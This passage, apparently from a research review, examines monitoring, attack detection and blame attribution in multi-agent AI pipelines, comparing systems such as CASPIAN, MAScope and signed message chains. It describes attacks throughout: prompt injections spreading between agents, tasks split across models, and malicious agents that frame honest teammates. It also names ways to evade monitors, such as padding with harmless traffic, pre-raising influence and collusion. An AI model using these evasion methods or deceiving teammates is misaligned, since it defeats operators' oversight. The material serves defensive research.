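Securing each model separately would help most against AESOP. If the detector never reported cars that weren't there, the attacker would have nothing to send to the plate reader. But the detector's owner would have to know that false cars create far more work than false people, which depends on the rest of the pipeline. Better-trained agents would also resist some hostile web pages. Hardening the models would do little against the first two steps of the *Cascade* attack, which exploit software and hardware, and nothing against attacks that split a task between models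 so that the capable model gives only harmless answers.

The evidence for having models check one another is mixed. A second detector could overrule one that mistakenly reports a car, but AESOP's images transferred between detectors well enough to keep increasing the system's workload. In Mao and colleagues' tests, consulting all four agents cut the rate at which orchestrators adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the risk still spread in many tasks, and that share fell by only about five percentage points, partly because some of the extra answers supported the risky one. When a safer answer was available, it decided the outcome in only 25.0% of tasks. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it came later.

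A shared defence layer could notice that the plate reader was suddenly receiving over a thousand times its usual work, and Li and colleagues propose monitoring the use of each path for this reason. The layer could also check that a guardrail and an answering model had received identical text. (Detecting attacks that spread from agent to agent is harder, and the next section covers it.)

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor for split tasks that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker could still weaken it by adding many harmless requests or using several accounts. It is also limited to one company's traffic, so if the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, no defence layer covers both halves of the task.

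Restricting the links is the most direct answer to the confused deputy. Information-flow labels would stop the orchestrator from treating a web page as another agent's report, and least privilege would limit which agents can run code. Li and colleagues suggest a similar limit, a work budget for each branch of a pipeline. They did not test it, and it would have the same problem as a bounded queue, because once false cars have used up the budget, real ones must wait or go unread. But the operator would see when the limit was reached. A pipeline could also stop when its rewording component fails, which would turn the first step of the *Cascade* attack into an outage.

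The effect depended on the kind of restriction when Mao and colleagues tested three defences with one model, Minimax-M3. Proving that each agent's label was genuine raised the harm score with all three connecting programs, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case, apparently because it made the labels more convincing. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score itself fell with only one program and rose slightly with the other two. Requiring a check before any action helped with two programs but made most measurements worse with OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often had no safer answer to check against.

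Restrictions on the links between models can't stop an attacker from splitting a task between two models, because the only link is the attacker, who passes text from one model to the other.

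## Whether monitoring can be made consistent across components

Some attacks in the previous section can be detected only by comparing records from several components. For example, a guardrail and an answering model may receive different versions of the same request. Comparing records is possible only if they mean the same thing in every component, which is hard to arrange when the components differ in type, age and owner.

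### Why the records differ

A malware model returns a probability, an object detector returns a list of boxes, and a language model returns text. Their monitors also produce scores on different scales. Converting the scores to ranks, as in joint calibration, puts them on a common scale, but the operator must first decide what to score. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that nobody has defined the right unit to score for agents. A single model call is too small, a complete run takes a lot of resources to examine, and production systems rarely repeat a task often enough to compare many runs. Web monitoring usually treats a service as healthy if it returns the standard success code, but an agent can return that code with a wrong answer. An error may also appear long after its cause, as when an outdated memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

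Differences between servers' clocks also cause trouble. Suppose one server's clock is 300 milliseconds ahead of another's, and a message from the first to the second takes 50 milliseconds. The logs will show the message arriving 250 milliseconds before it was sent, and a monitor that sorts events by time will put the effect before its cause.

Some evidence is available from only some components. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) presents a detector that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, because a corrupted agent's text can still look plausible. A company that rents a model from an outside supplier usually can't access the model's activations, so it needs a different detector for that component. Independent agents may have even less evidence in common. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared proxy that receives prompts,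 tool calls, rough outcomes and timings, but nothing from inside the agents.

Updating one model can shift the monitor's scores for the next model, even if that next model hasn't changed. Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so that 1% of harmless requests set off an alarm. An update to the previous model then makes its summaries longer, which raises every score by one standard deviation. The threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about 9% of harmless requests exceed it. If the update had lowered the scores instead, false alarms would almost disappear, but the monitor would miss more attacks.

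### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected problems of this kind for NIST. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table shows how each category applies to the invoice system described earlier.

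| Category | Question | Example for an invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the first model still read amounts correctly? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does every component respond on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for its users? | Can a clerk tell why a payment was held? |
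| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Is someone testing altered invoices? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Do its records meet accounting rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do its errors delay pay for many small suppliers? |

Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to operational monitoring. When components run on separate infrastructure, their logs are hard to collect and combine, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. This fragmentation also hampers security monitoring, and operational measures are a poor substitute for it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can fully compromise an agent while its ordinary health measures stay normal.

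Workshop participants also struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to find out what outside applications did with their data. One said that teams calculated metrics so differently that it was hard to build a shared monitoring platform. Another wanted a common layer that would work across providers. Companies can't always share more data, because activity logs may contain personal information that the law doesn't let them pass on without consent.

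Rao and colleagues provide evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they did not measure how often each problem occurs or test any remedy, and their literature review stops in June 2025. They also do not give instructions, though their participants repeatedly asked for guidance. On multi-agent systems they offer little more than a few warnings, for example that agent identifiers are not yet standard and that long agent tasks are expensive to monitor.

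### Common trace formats

The main candidate for a common format is OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its activity. It divides a trace into spans, each a record of one timed step, such as a model call. A span includes the identifier of its parent, the step that started it, so a collector can put the two in the right order even when their clocks differ. A companion standard, W3C Trace Context, carries the trace's identifier from one service to the next in a message header.

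OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to facts such as the model's provider, the model requested, the model that responded and the number of tokens used. They now cover agents, workflows and tool calls. Recording which model responded helps with consistency because it can reveal some of the updates that change the system's normal behavior.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives their status as "Development", and *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports the same status in November 2026. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public date for a stable version. One release renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". To avoid breaking users' software, OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools not to switch to newer conventions by default.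 A system with old and new components can therefore record the same fact under two names, and a search for one name will miss records stored under the other.

Suppliers also group their records differently. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), Amazon's agent service arranges them as sessions, traces and spans. LangSmith, a monitoring product for language-model applications, groups runs into traces and traces into projects, and links the turns of a conversation with a separate thread identifier. It allows at most 25,000 runs per trace. An engineer can translate between the two, but has to decide whether an Amazon session corresponds to a LangSmith thread.

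A shared format does not by itself make a request easy to follow across agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents all record their work with OpenTelemetry, but each writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The system does not yet pass the trace's identifier along with messages between agents, which would make it possible to follow a request directly.

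Complete records can also be ambiguous. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that different patterns of delegation can leave identical logs. For example, a log might show that a payments agent sent money but not which agent had authorised it. The paper proposes adding records of who delegated what to the existing formats. Without such additions, a common format lets a collector read all the records together but does not provide information that no component recorded.

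### How CASPIAN measures influence

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of system-wide detection. Its detector looks for attacks that enter at one agent and spread to others. It measures how strongly the agents influence one another and raises an alarm when the pattern of influence changes, which avoids the problem of comparing suspicion scores from different components.

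CASPIAN follows four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and execution. The execution channel contains no text, only facts such as how long an agent took, how many tokens it used and whether it failed. An adapter translates each framework's logs into events with a source agent, a target agent, a channel and some content, and CASPIAN turns each event into a short list of numbers. For each pair of agents and each channel, it then estimates

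influence = I(u; v | h)

Here u describes what the source agent did, v describes what the target agent did, and h summarises the target's earlier behaviour in that channel. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much u helps to predict v once h is known. If a payments agent asks for bank details on every turn, another agent's message about bank details does not help to predict the next request. If the payments agent has never asked for them and does so straight after such a message, the estimated influence is high.

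Venkatesh and colleagues call this influence causal but acknowledge that they mean predictive, since CASPIAN never intervenes to see what would have happened without the message. Two agents that react to the same outside event could therefore appear to influence each other.

Five agents form 20 ordered pairs, and CASPIAN measures influence through four channels, so it makes up to 80 estimates per turn. It combines the channels into one matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the influence of agent i on agent j, and scales the entries to allow for agents that send or receive a lot. It then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, λ1 and λ2, which measure the strength of its two main patterns of influence. If the only influence is from a manager to every other agent, the matrix has one pattern and λ2 is zero. If the other agents start to influence one another, λ2 rises.

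The normalized gap between the patterns is g = 1 − λ2/λ1. A "watch" condition is met when total influence (λ1 + λ2) rises, g falls, and λ1 rises, all in the same turn. For example, if λ1 goes from 1.0 to 1.5 and λ2 goes from 0.2 to 0.9 in one turn, total influence doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 and g falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Because λ1 has also risen, the condition is met.

An immediate alarm requires two further conditions. First, the ratio must have changed suddenly, or the influence must be spread across the four channels at least as widely as an even split between two of them. Second, there must be a strong route along which influence can travel between agents. If these conditions aren't met, CASPIAN waits 1/g turns, rounded up (three in the example). It then raises an alarm if the watch condition held for at least half of those turns and at least one turn showed a sudden change or a wide spread.

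The published formulas are less selective than this description suggests. The test for a sudden change compares the relative rise in the ratio with the fall in the gap. In the example, the ratio rose by 0.4 from a starting value of 0.2, a relative rise of 2, while the gap fell by 0.4. The relative rise is always larger because the starting ratio is below 1, so every turn that meets the watch condition also passes. The route test compares the weakest link in the best route with a weighted average of all the links. If a single link counts as a route, as the definition allows, the strongest link in the matrix always passes.

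The scaling is also unclear. If CASPIAN divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column totals, as the printed formula seems to show, λ1 is always close to 1 and could never reach 1.5. Venkatesh and colleagues found that removing the route test or the scaling changed their results, so their code probably differs from the printed formulas. An engineer working from the paper alone would get an alarm every time the watch condition was met.

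### What the CASPIAN experiments found

The tests used 727 scenarios from two collections of attacks on multi-agent systems, 558 with an attack and 169 benign. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario on four frameworks for building such systems, which gave 2,908 traces. The table shows the results for one framework, AutoGen, with the agents running on GPT-5.4. The judge is a language model that checks the agents' exchanges for signs of an attack.

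| Method | Attacks detected at 5% false positives | Attacks detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Message filter (Prompt Guard 2) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Judge reading one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Judge reading ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Judge reading the full trace | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| Best graph method (BlindGuard) | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The judge's results are good evidence that a wider view helps, because its method stays the same while the amount it reads increases. CASPIAN's lead over the full-trace judge suggests that the pattern of influence contains information that a judge misses when reading the text.

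However, the two columns measure different things. For the first, Venkatesh and colleagues gave each trace the highest score it reached, which is known only after the run has finished. The second uses the live alarm, but they do not report how often that alarm goes off in benign runs. An operator therefore can't conclude that CASPIAN catches 79% of attacks within five turns at a false-positive rate of 5%.

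The paper's results for CASPIAN on another framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. The comparison with other methods lists a detection rate of 84.2%, but the six rates broken down by collection and type of attack range from 71.8% to 76.1%, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The AutoGen figures are consistent, since 86.8% lies within their range of 81.3% to 88.8%. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 79.0% across all frameworks.

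The small number of benign cases limits what can be concluded from any of these figures. Five percent of AutoGen's 169 benign traces is about eight, so a handful of unusual runs determined the threshold. Eight false alarms in 169 runs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 9%. The benign runs also lack variety, because 69 of them are mathematics and coding tasks from one collection.

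CASPIAN depends on complete traces. Its overall detection rate fell from 79.0% to 61.2% when it had only messages. Adding memory and tools raised the rate to 75.3%, and adding the execution channel restored it to 79.0%. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that performance may fall towards these lower levels when part of the trace is missing. An operator would be in roughly the messages-only situation if an outside supplier returned only an agent's final message.

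The CASPIAN detector performed fairly well with different language models. On AutoGen, its AUROC ranged from 0.861 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.949 with a small DeepSeek model. But the paper reports no test on a system whose agents use different models, which is where consistent monitoring is hardest. CASPIAN added less than 1% (84 to 287 milliseconds) to the time each turn took and made no extra calls to a language model.

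No adaptive attacker was part of the tests, and Venkatesh and colleagues leave attackers who try to evade this kind of monitoring to future work. The watch condition compares each turn only with the one before it. An attacker might therefore begin with a burst of harmless activity, so that influence is already high when the attack starts and has no need to rise further. Whether this would work is unknown, but CASPIAN's detection rates come from attackers who had no reason to try it. (CASPIAN also names the agent where it estimates that the attack entered, which is a separate test of its influence matrix.)

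### MAScope and operating-system logs

*Beyond Input Guardrails* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MAScope, a system that follows information as it passes between agents and into the computer's files, programs and network connections. The revised paper, *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), renames the system AScope.

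In one example, an email contains a hidden instruction. A planning agent asks a second agent for employees' addresses and a third to send them messages. The database query and the emails look legitimate individually, so a monitor must see the whole path to detect that an outsider's email caused the company to send phishing messages to its own staff.

MAScope matches the agents' logs with operating system records by time and by the names of the things involved, then joins them into one graph. It gives more weight to steps that involve secrets, risky operations or untrusted destinations. A language model checks the highest-scoring paths against three rules: the actions must fit the user's task, sensitive data must not go to untrusted places, and a component must not gain powers it should not have.

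Cai and colleagues tested MAScope on ten attack scenarios based on an industry list of risks to agents, which includes insecure communication between agents and failures that spread. MAScope correctly identified 55 of the 72 agents, files and other items involved in the attacks, with two false identifications, for an F1 score of 85.3%. It recovered 13 of the 23 complete attack paths, with three false ones, for an F1 score of 66.7%. When the same language model read the raw logs without the graph, the F1 score for identifying items fell to 21.9%, so joining the records accounted for most of that score. All ten scenarios contained attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often MAScope would raise an alarm during normal work.

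A second test used 645 published traces from AgentDojo, which have no operating-system records. MAScope and a simpler checker called AlignmentCheck, using the same language model, each caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks. MAScope's false-positive rate was 22.7%, against 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. These false positives were runs in which an attacker had planted an instruction but failed to achieve the goal, which many operators would want to know about. Even so, the more elaborate MAScope did worse with half of its evidence missing, much as CASPIAN did with messages alone.

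The two systems suit different attacks. CASPIAN needs no list of secrets or trusted destinations, but it could miss a theft that one agent carries out alone, because little influence would pass between agents. MAScope could catch that theft if the data went to an untrusted address, but it is much slower. It took between 52 and 197 seconds, depending on the language model, to analyse one scenario of about 2,000 log entries, and an agent could finish sending the data in that time. No shared test compares the two systems, and their scores measure different things.

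### The case for local monitors

Defenders of separate monitoring can reply that joining logs is not worth the effort. A monitor built for one component can use that component's inputs, outputs and, where available, activations. The component's owner keeps the records, and nobody has to write an adapter for every other team's format.

*MAS-Guard* (2026), which combines local and system-wide checks, provides some support. On one benchmark, 15.0% of attacks succeeded with only the local guard active, compared with 36.6% with only the system-wide checks, which a language model performs. For attacks that falsely report a task as complete, the rates were 17.0% and 63.2%. In one case, a retrieved document contained an instruction for an agent to solve an unrelated mathematics exercise. The local guard blocked the document before the agent received it, but the attack succeeded when only the system-wide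 checks were active.

These results seem to conflict with CASPIAN's, in which the message filter caught only 28% of attacks, but the benchmarks and monitors differ. Prompt Guard 2 is a general filter for suspicious text, while the guard in *MAS-Guard* checks the inputs, tool calls and tool results of the agent it protects. CASPIAN's experiments may therefore understate what well-designed local monitors can do.

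Pooling records can hide an attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that averages over a team can mask one agent's unusual behaviour. If ten agents each make 20 tool calls an hour and an attacker raises one agent's rate to 60, the team's average rises only from 20 to 24. A monitor on that agent would register a threefold increase. A central system can avoid this problem by keeping each agent's figures separate, but it must then store and process more data.

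The burden of monitoring depends on the system. CASPIAN needs little computing time, so most of the work is in collecting complete traces and maintaining the adapters. MAScope adds substantial delay and privacy risk because it collects records of files and network connections as well as the agents' text. Cai and colleagues themselves advise operators to collect as little as possible and restrict access to the logs.

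Local monitors are easier to maintain, but the teams that run them still have to tell one another about new versions so that each team can reset its thresholds.

Some attacks also can't be detected by any local monitor. *SafeFlow* (2026) distinguishes dangers already visible to one agent from those that appear only when several agents' messages and actions are viewed together. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) argues that a stronger local detector can't help if each piece is indistinguishable from harmless traffic in its own setting. The email in Cai and colleagues' example shows how local monitors and monitors that track several agents can complement each other. A good local filter might stop the email on arrival, but if it gets through, each later step looks like ordinary office work.

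An operator can combine local and central monitoring by leaving the text with each local monitor and sending only a short record to a central collector. The record might contain the request's identifier, the model's version, the time taken and the rank of the monitor's score. This would be enough to detect sudden changes in workload, unannounced updates and several mildly suspicious steps in one request, but not to build CASPIAN's full matrix, which needs a representation of what the agents wrote. If the local monitors scored every step of an attack as harmless, the collector would receive only ordinary ranks.

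## Whether an attack can be traced to its source

After an alarm, an operator may want to know which component failed, where the attack entered, and whether the same attacker was behind other incidents. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the first model report 12,000 instead of 1,200, the summarizer repeats the figure, and the last model approves the payment. The attack entered at the first model, but the easiest fix may be to make the last model check purchase orders. Knowing this would not tell the operator who wrote the instruction.

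### Blame by replacement

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examines the captioning system described earlier, a chain of object detector, language model and caption ranker. The system captioned a photograph with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake", and all three models contributed to the error. The detector listed a blender, though with a fairly low confidence of 0.57. The language model used the word in an odd sentence, which it ranked only 108th of its 500 candidates. The ranker could compare that sentence with the photograph and still chose it.

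Kästner and colleagues point out that an engineer can find the fault in conventional software by checking each module's output against its input until one module fails. The captioning models can't be checked this way because they have no specifications.

Nushi and colleagues instead measured blame by replacement. They corrected one component's output, reran the components after it, and compared the final results:

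blame for component i = quality with i's output corrected − original quality

Crowdworkers supplied the corrections for 1,000 photographs and judged the captions before and after.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Object detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Caption ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

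Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. This is partly because the ranker comes last, so a corrected choice of caption goes straight to the user, while a corrected list of objects still has to pass through two imperfect models. Even a perfect ranker would have its limits, because for 19% of the photographs most workers found no good caption among the ranker's top ten.

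Blame measured in this way can be negative. When workers corrected only the verbs in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model sometimes failed to build a sensible sentence around the right verb, and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". A drop of seven photographs in 1,000 could be chance, but the earlier teddy-bear caption shows the same effect in a single case.

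Correcting one component at a time can also mislead. If two components would each spoil the result on their own, correcting either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be at fault. If correcting either one would rescue the result, each appears fully responsible for the failure. Telling these cases apart requires testing combinations of corrections. Three components have 7 combinations. Baidu's Apollo driving system, which Kästner and colleagues give as an example of a large composition, has 18 models and therefore 262,143 combinations. One complete round of corrections to the captioning system cost $1,850, and it was possible only because people could read and correct what the models passed to one another.

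### Finding the failed step in an agent's log

Researchers apply the same idea to the logs of language-model agents. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned failure into success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts. For their dataset, Who&When, human annotators marked the responsible agent and step in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In the methods they tested, a language model tried to identify both by reading the log, without rerunning anything. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

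Tracing failures was difficult partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. If an agent's report leaves out a warning, the agent may have ignored the warning or never seen it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably assign blame from outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three agent systems, along with each agent's instructions and inputs, the tool records, and working copies of the systems for reruns.

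| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Fuller traces helped far more than reruns, which found the right step in only six more of the 220 failures. The rerun method was simple, listing suspect steps from the trace and then replaying single steps to check them, so a more thorough search might find more. The figures for full traces and reruns also assume that the investigator knows the correct result. Without that knowledge, accuracy in identifying the step from a full trace fell from 30% to 26%.

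Errors near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, attribution found the right step for 52% of failures that began in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third, and 8% in the first third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later. An attacker's instruction that enters early and does its damage late would be hard to trace for the same reason.

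The two benchmarks also use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 5. Under the Who&When rule, step 3 is decisive because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Under the rule Chen and colleagues use in TraceElephant, step 5 is to blame because the system could still have recovered until then. An investigator needs the Who&When rule to find the source of an attack and the TraceElephant rule to find a defence that failed. Even with a fixed rule, people don't fully agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, TraceElephant's annotators scored 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, before they discussed the uncertain cases.

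Fuller traces help, but long ones are harder for language models to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore shorten the trace first with DuoTrace, a neural network trained to reconstruct the steps of successful runs. It reconstructs unusual steps badly, so a large error marks a step as suspicious. DuoTrace keeps the most suspicious 20% of steps, along with the steps that called them and the steps they called, and passes these to a language model. On Who&When, this improved six existing methods by an average of 11.2 percentage points at identifying the agent at fault and 7.7 at identifying the step.

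Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, trace errors by examining how agents use the information they receive. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A map of which steps relied on which would link all these steps without showing where the error began. BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. For the most important of these links, it then checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. A final judgment considers these findings but may still choose any step as the source of the error. Adding the map alone had mixed effects on accuracy. Adding the findings about each link raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step by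 a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this.

The next table compares results on the 184 Who&When failures. The BLADE figures combine its results on the two parts of the dataset. CORRECT is an existing method that uses a language model.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in the 2025 paper | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% |
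| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 64.1% | 46.7% |

Part of the progress since 2025 comes from better language models. With a plain prompt and no filter, the four models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested found the right step in 16.3% to 32.6% of cases. The methods in the table used different models, so their scores don't show whether DuoTrace or BLADE is better. On the 58 failures from a hand-built system, which have longer and more complex logs, BLADE and CORRECT with DuoTrace each found the right step only 31.0% of the time.

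Guo and colleagues report higher average accuracy for BLADE over 1,228 failed runs, 66.8% for identifying the agent responsible and 57.6% for identifying the step. But these averages give equal weight to five sets of runs, and researchers had inserted the errors in three of them. In the largest of these, BLADE found the right step 80.9% of the time. Inserted errors may stand out from the surrounding steps more than natural ones do.

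### When the culprit hides

Unlike an agent that fails by accident, an attacker may try to shift the blame. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 attacks by a malicious agent on its teammates. In one, the malicious agent tells an honest agent to return a wrong answer, so the honest agent's name is on the result.

Methods built to trace accidental failures can miss deliberate attacks. Laws and colleagues used a language model to name the agent that made the mistake, with a prompt adapted from the Who&When work. The model identified the malicious agent in 94% of cases when that agent simply gave a wrong answer, but in only 30% when it kept passing work to its least capable teammate and 14% when it asked another agent to reveal its stored memories. The task could still end with the right answer under the last two attacks,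 so there might be no mistake to find. Using a prompt that described an adversary and its possible aims raised accuracy on these attacks to 92% and 100%, respectively. High accuracy on accidental failures is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace an attack.

### Where the attack entered

CASPIAN, which raises an alarm when the pattern of influence among agents changes, also tries to identify the agent where the attack entered. It takes the influence matrix from the turn when it first detected a possible attack and adds up each agent's influence on all the others. The agent with the largest total is the estimated origin. CASPIAN also identifies an amplifier, which sends out much more influence than it receives, and a bridge, which relays the attack by receiving and sending a lot of influence.

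Venkatesh and colleagues tested this in six settings, pairing each of two collections of attacks with each of three frameworks. They included only attacks that had spread.

| Role | Correctly named (lowest and highest setting) |
|---|---|
| Origin | 73–86% |
| Amplifier | 69–81% |
| Bridge | 65–73% |
| All three | 33–51% |

Agents that relay an attack are hard to identify because a busy manager also receives and sends a lot in normal operation. For the same reason, a manager could be mistaken for the attack's origin. Suppose an attack enters through a document-retrieval agent that influences only the manager, with a strength of 0.6, and the manager then influences three other agents with a strength of 0.3 each. The manager's total influence is 0.9, compared with the retrieval agent's 0.6, so CASPIAN would name the manager as the origin. Using the matrix from the first suspicious turn helps,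 unless the manager has already passed the attack on by then.

In each of the six settings, the figure for all three roles together equals the product of the three separate rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. In the best setting, for example, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 is 0.509, the reported value. This would happen if errors in the three roles were independent, but such close agreement in all six settings suggests that someone multiplied the rates instead of counting the cases. The attribution results leave out MetaGPT, one of the two frameworks on which CASPIAN's detection was weakest.

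An investigator who identifies the first affected agent still doesn't know the attack's full path. The agent may have read the attacker's text in an email, a web page or a shared file. To find which one, the investigator needs provenance records that link each message to the material it drew on. The influence matrix contains only agents, so it can't provide these links.

### What signatures can prove

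Logs are poor evidence if a malicious agent can edit them. Laws and colleagues address this problem for teams of agents that belong to different owners and have no central manager. Each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent it chooses. No defence layer sees all the traffic, so the agents themselves have to carry the record.

Every message contains the sender, the receiver, the step number, the work done, the work remaining and a deadline. It also contains a short fingerprint of the previous message, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character of that message. The sender signs the whole message with a secret key and attaches it to the record so far. By the end of the task, the user has a chain of signed messages, each of which can be used to check the one before it.

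Suppose agent A reads 1,200 from an invoice, agent B summarises it, agent C makes the payment, and each agent signs its messages. If B changes the figure in A's message to 12,000, A's signature no longer matches, and C can reject the message. If B leaves A's message alone but writes 12,000 in its own summary, every signature is valid. An auditor who reads the messages can then see that the figure changed at B, and B's signature proves that B wrote it. But if A originally reported 12,000, the signatures show only that A introduced the figure, not whether A falsified it, misread the invoice or received a doctored scan.

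Laws and colleagues prove that nobody can forge an honest agent's message, or alter the history it confirmed, without breaking the signature method or the hash function. They also prove that an auditor can show an agent is dishonest by obtaining two different messages it signed for the same step of the same task, because an honest agent never sends both.

In other disputes, the auditor can only narrow the blame to two agents. If C complains that B's message had an invalid signature, the auditor blames both, because B may have sent a bad message or C may be lying, and no neutral party saw the exchange. If a task never finishes, the auditor collects the longest valid record that any agent holds and blames the last sender and the intended receiver. At least one of them must be at fault if messages between honest agents always arrive and honest agents always respond in time.

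When an attack breaks no rule of the protocol, a language model reads the messages and names a culprit. Laws and colleagues tested the complete system with four agents that had to pool scattered information to solve a puzzle. They report that it detected and correctly attributed 98% of attacks, counting an attribution as correct if the malicious agent was among those blamed. In four of the 13 types of attack, the system always blamed two agents, one of them innocent. Counting those cases as half right lowers the average to 83%.

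The test provides little evidence about detection in the remaining nine types. The language model was told that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none was obviously guilty. The audit included no honest runs, so it can't show how often the model would accuse an agent in an innocent team. It is easier to pick a culprit when an attack is known to have happened, and a random choice among four agents would be right 25% of the time. The model's 97% on these nine types is still far better than chance.

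Its weakest result, 83%, was for a malicious agent that passed on a false intermediate result, as in the invoice example. When the malicious agent took part, this attack spoiled the final answer in 46% of the tasks that the team could otherwise solve, compared with 100% when the agent returned a wrong answer. An attacker who chooses this method because it is harder to trace will therefore succeed less often.

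Laws and colleagues assume that agents do not collude, and collusion could change these results. Two colluding agents could sign any account of their exchanges they liked, and an auditor instructed to name one culprit would miss the accomplice. The traces also came from attacks on the undefended system, so the attackers never had to evade the auditor. An attacker who knew that a language model would read the record might write messages to mislead that model.

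Checking every signature at every step adds a negligible delay compared with the time the language models take, and the language model's reading takes about three seconds. The signatures identify an agent but not who controlled it. Laws and colleagues call an agent malicious whether its owner built it to cheat or an outsider took it over with a prompt injection.

### Linking attacks on unconnected agents

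An attacker who moves between agents may leave only one weak sign at each one. In an example from Park and colleagues, a coding agent receives a code review with a hidden instruction to steal a secret key. Its guardrail flags one suspicious action and closes the case. Minutes later, a reworded version reaches another team's customer-support agent, and then a third reaches a data-analysis agent. The agents share no messages or memory, so no chain of signatures connects them. Only the proxy that relays their traffic has records of all three sessions.

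Park and colleagues score how similar each pair of sessions is in tool use, writing style and timing. Tool use covers short sequences of tool calls, whether each call succeeded, and what the agent tried after a failure. Writing style covers fragments of three to five characters, which reflect habits of punctuation and phrasing. Timing covers the gaps between calls. Park and colleagues chose the weights using labelled sessions, where the best combination was 0.6 for tool use, 0.4 for style and zero for timing.

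The benchmark had about 2,000 sessions. About 70% were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks, and 15% belonged to campaigns in which one simulated attacker made several attacks. The method distinguished pairs of sessions from the same campaign from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.82. Tool use alone reached 0.78, style alone 0.71 and timing alone 0.56. Detectors designed for single sessions scored at most 0.52, barely better than chance, and language models asked to group the sessions did no better. A version that counted tool use and style equally scored 0.825, so the chosen weights did not improve the result.

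An AUROC of 0.82 is still too low for automatic decisions, because unrelated pairs far outnumber related ones. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of ten sessions accounts for only 45 of them. If the scores of related and unrelated pairs followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the 45 would also flag nearly 49,000 unrelated pairs. Park and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only sessions that another detector has already marked as suspicious, and having an analyst review the results.

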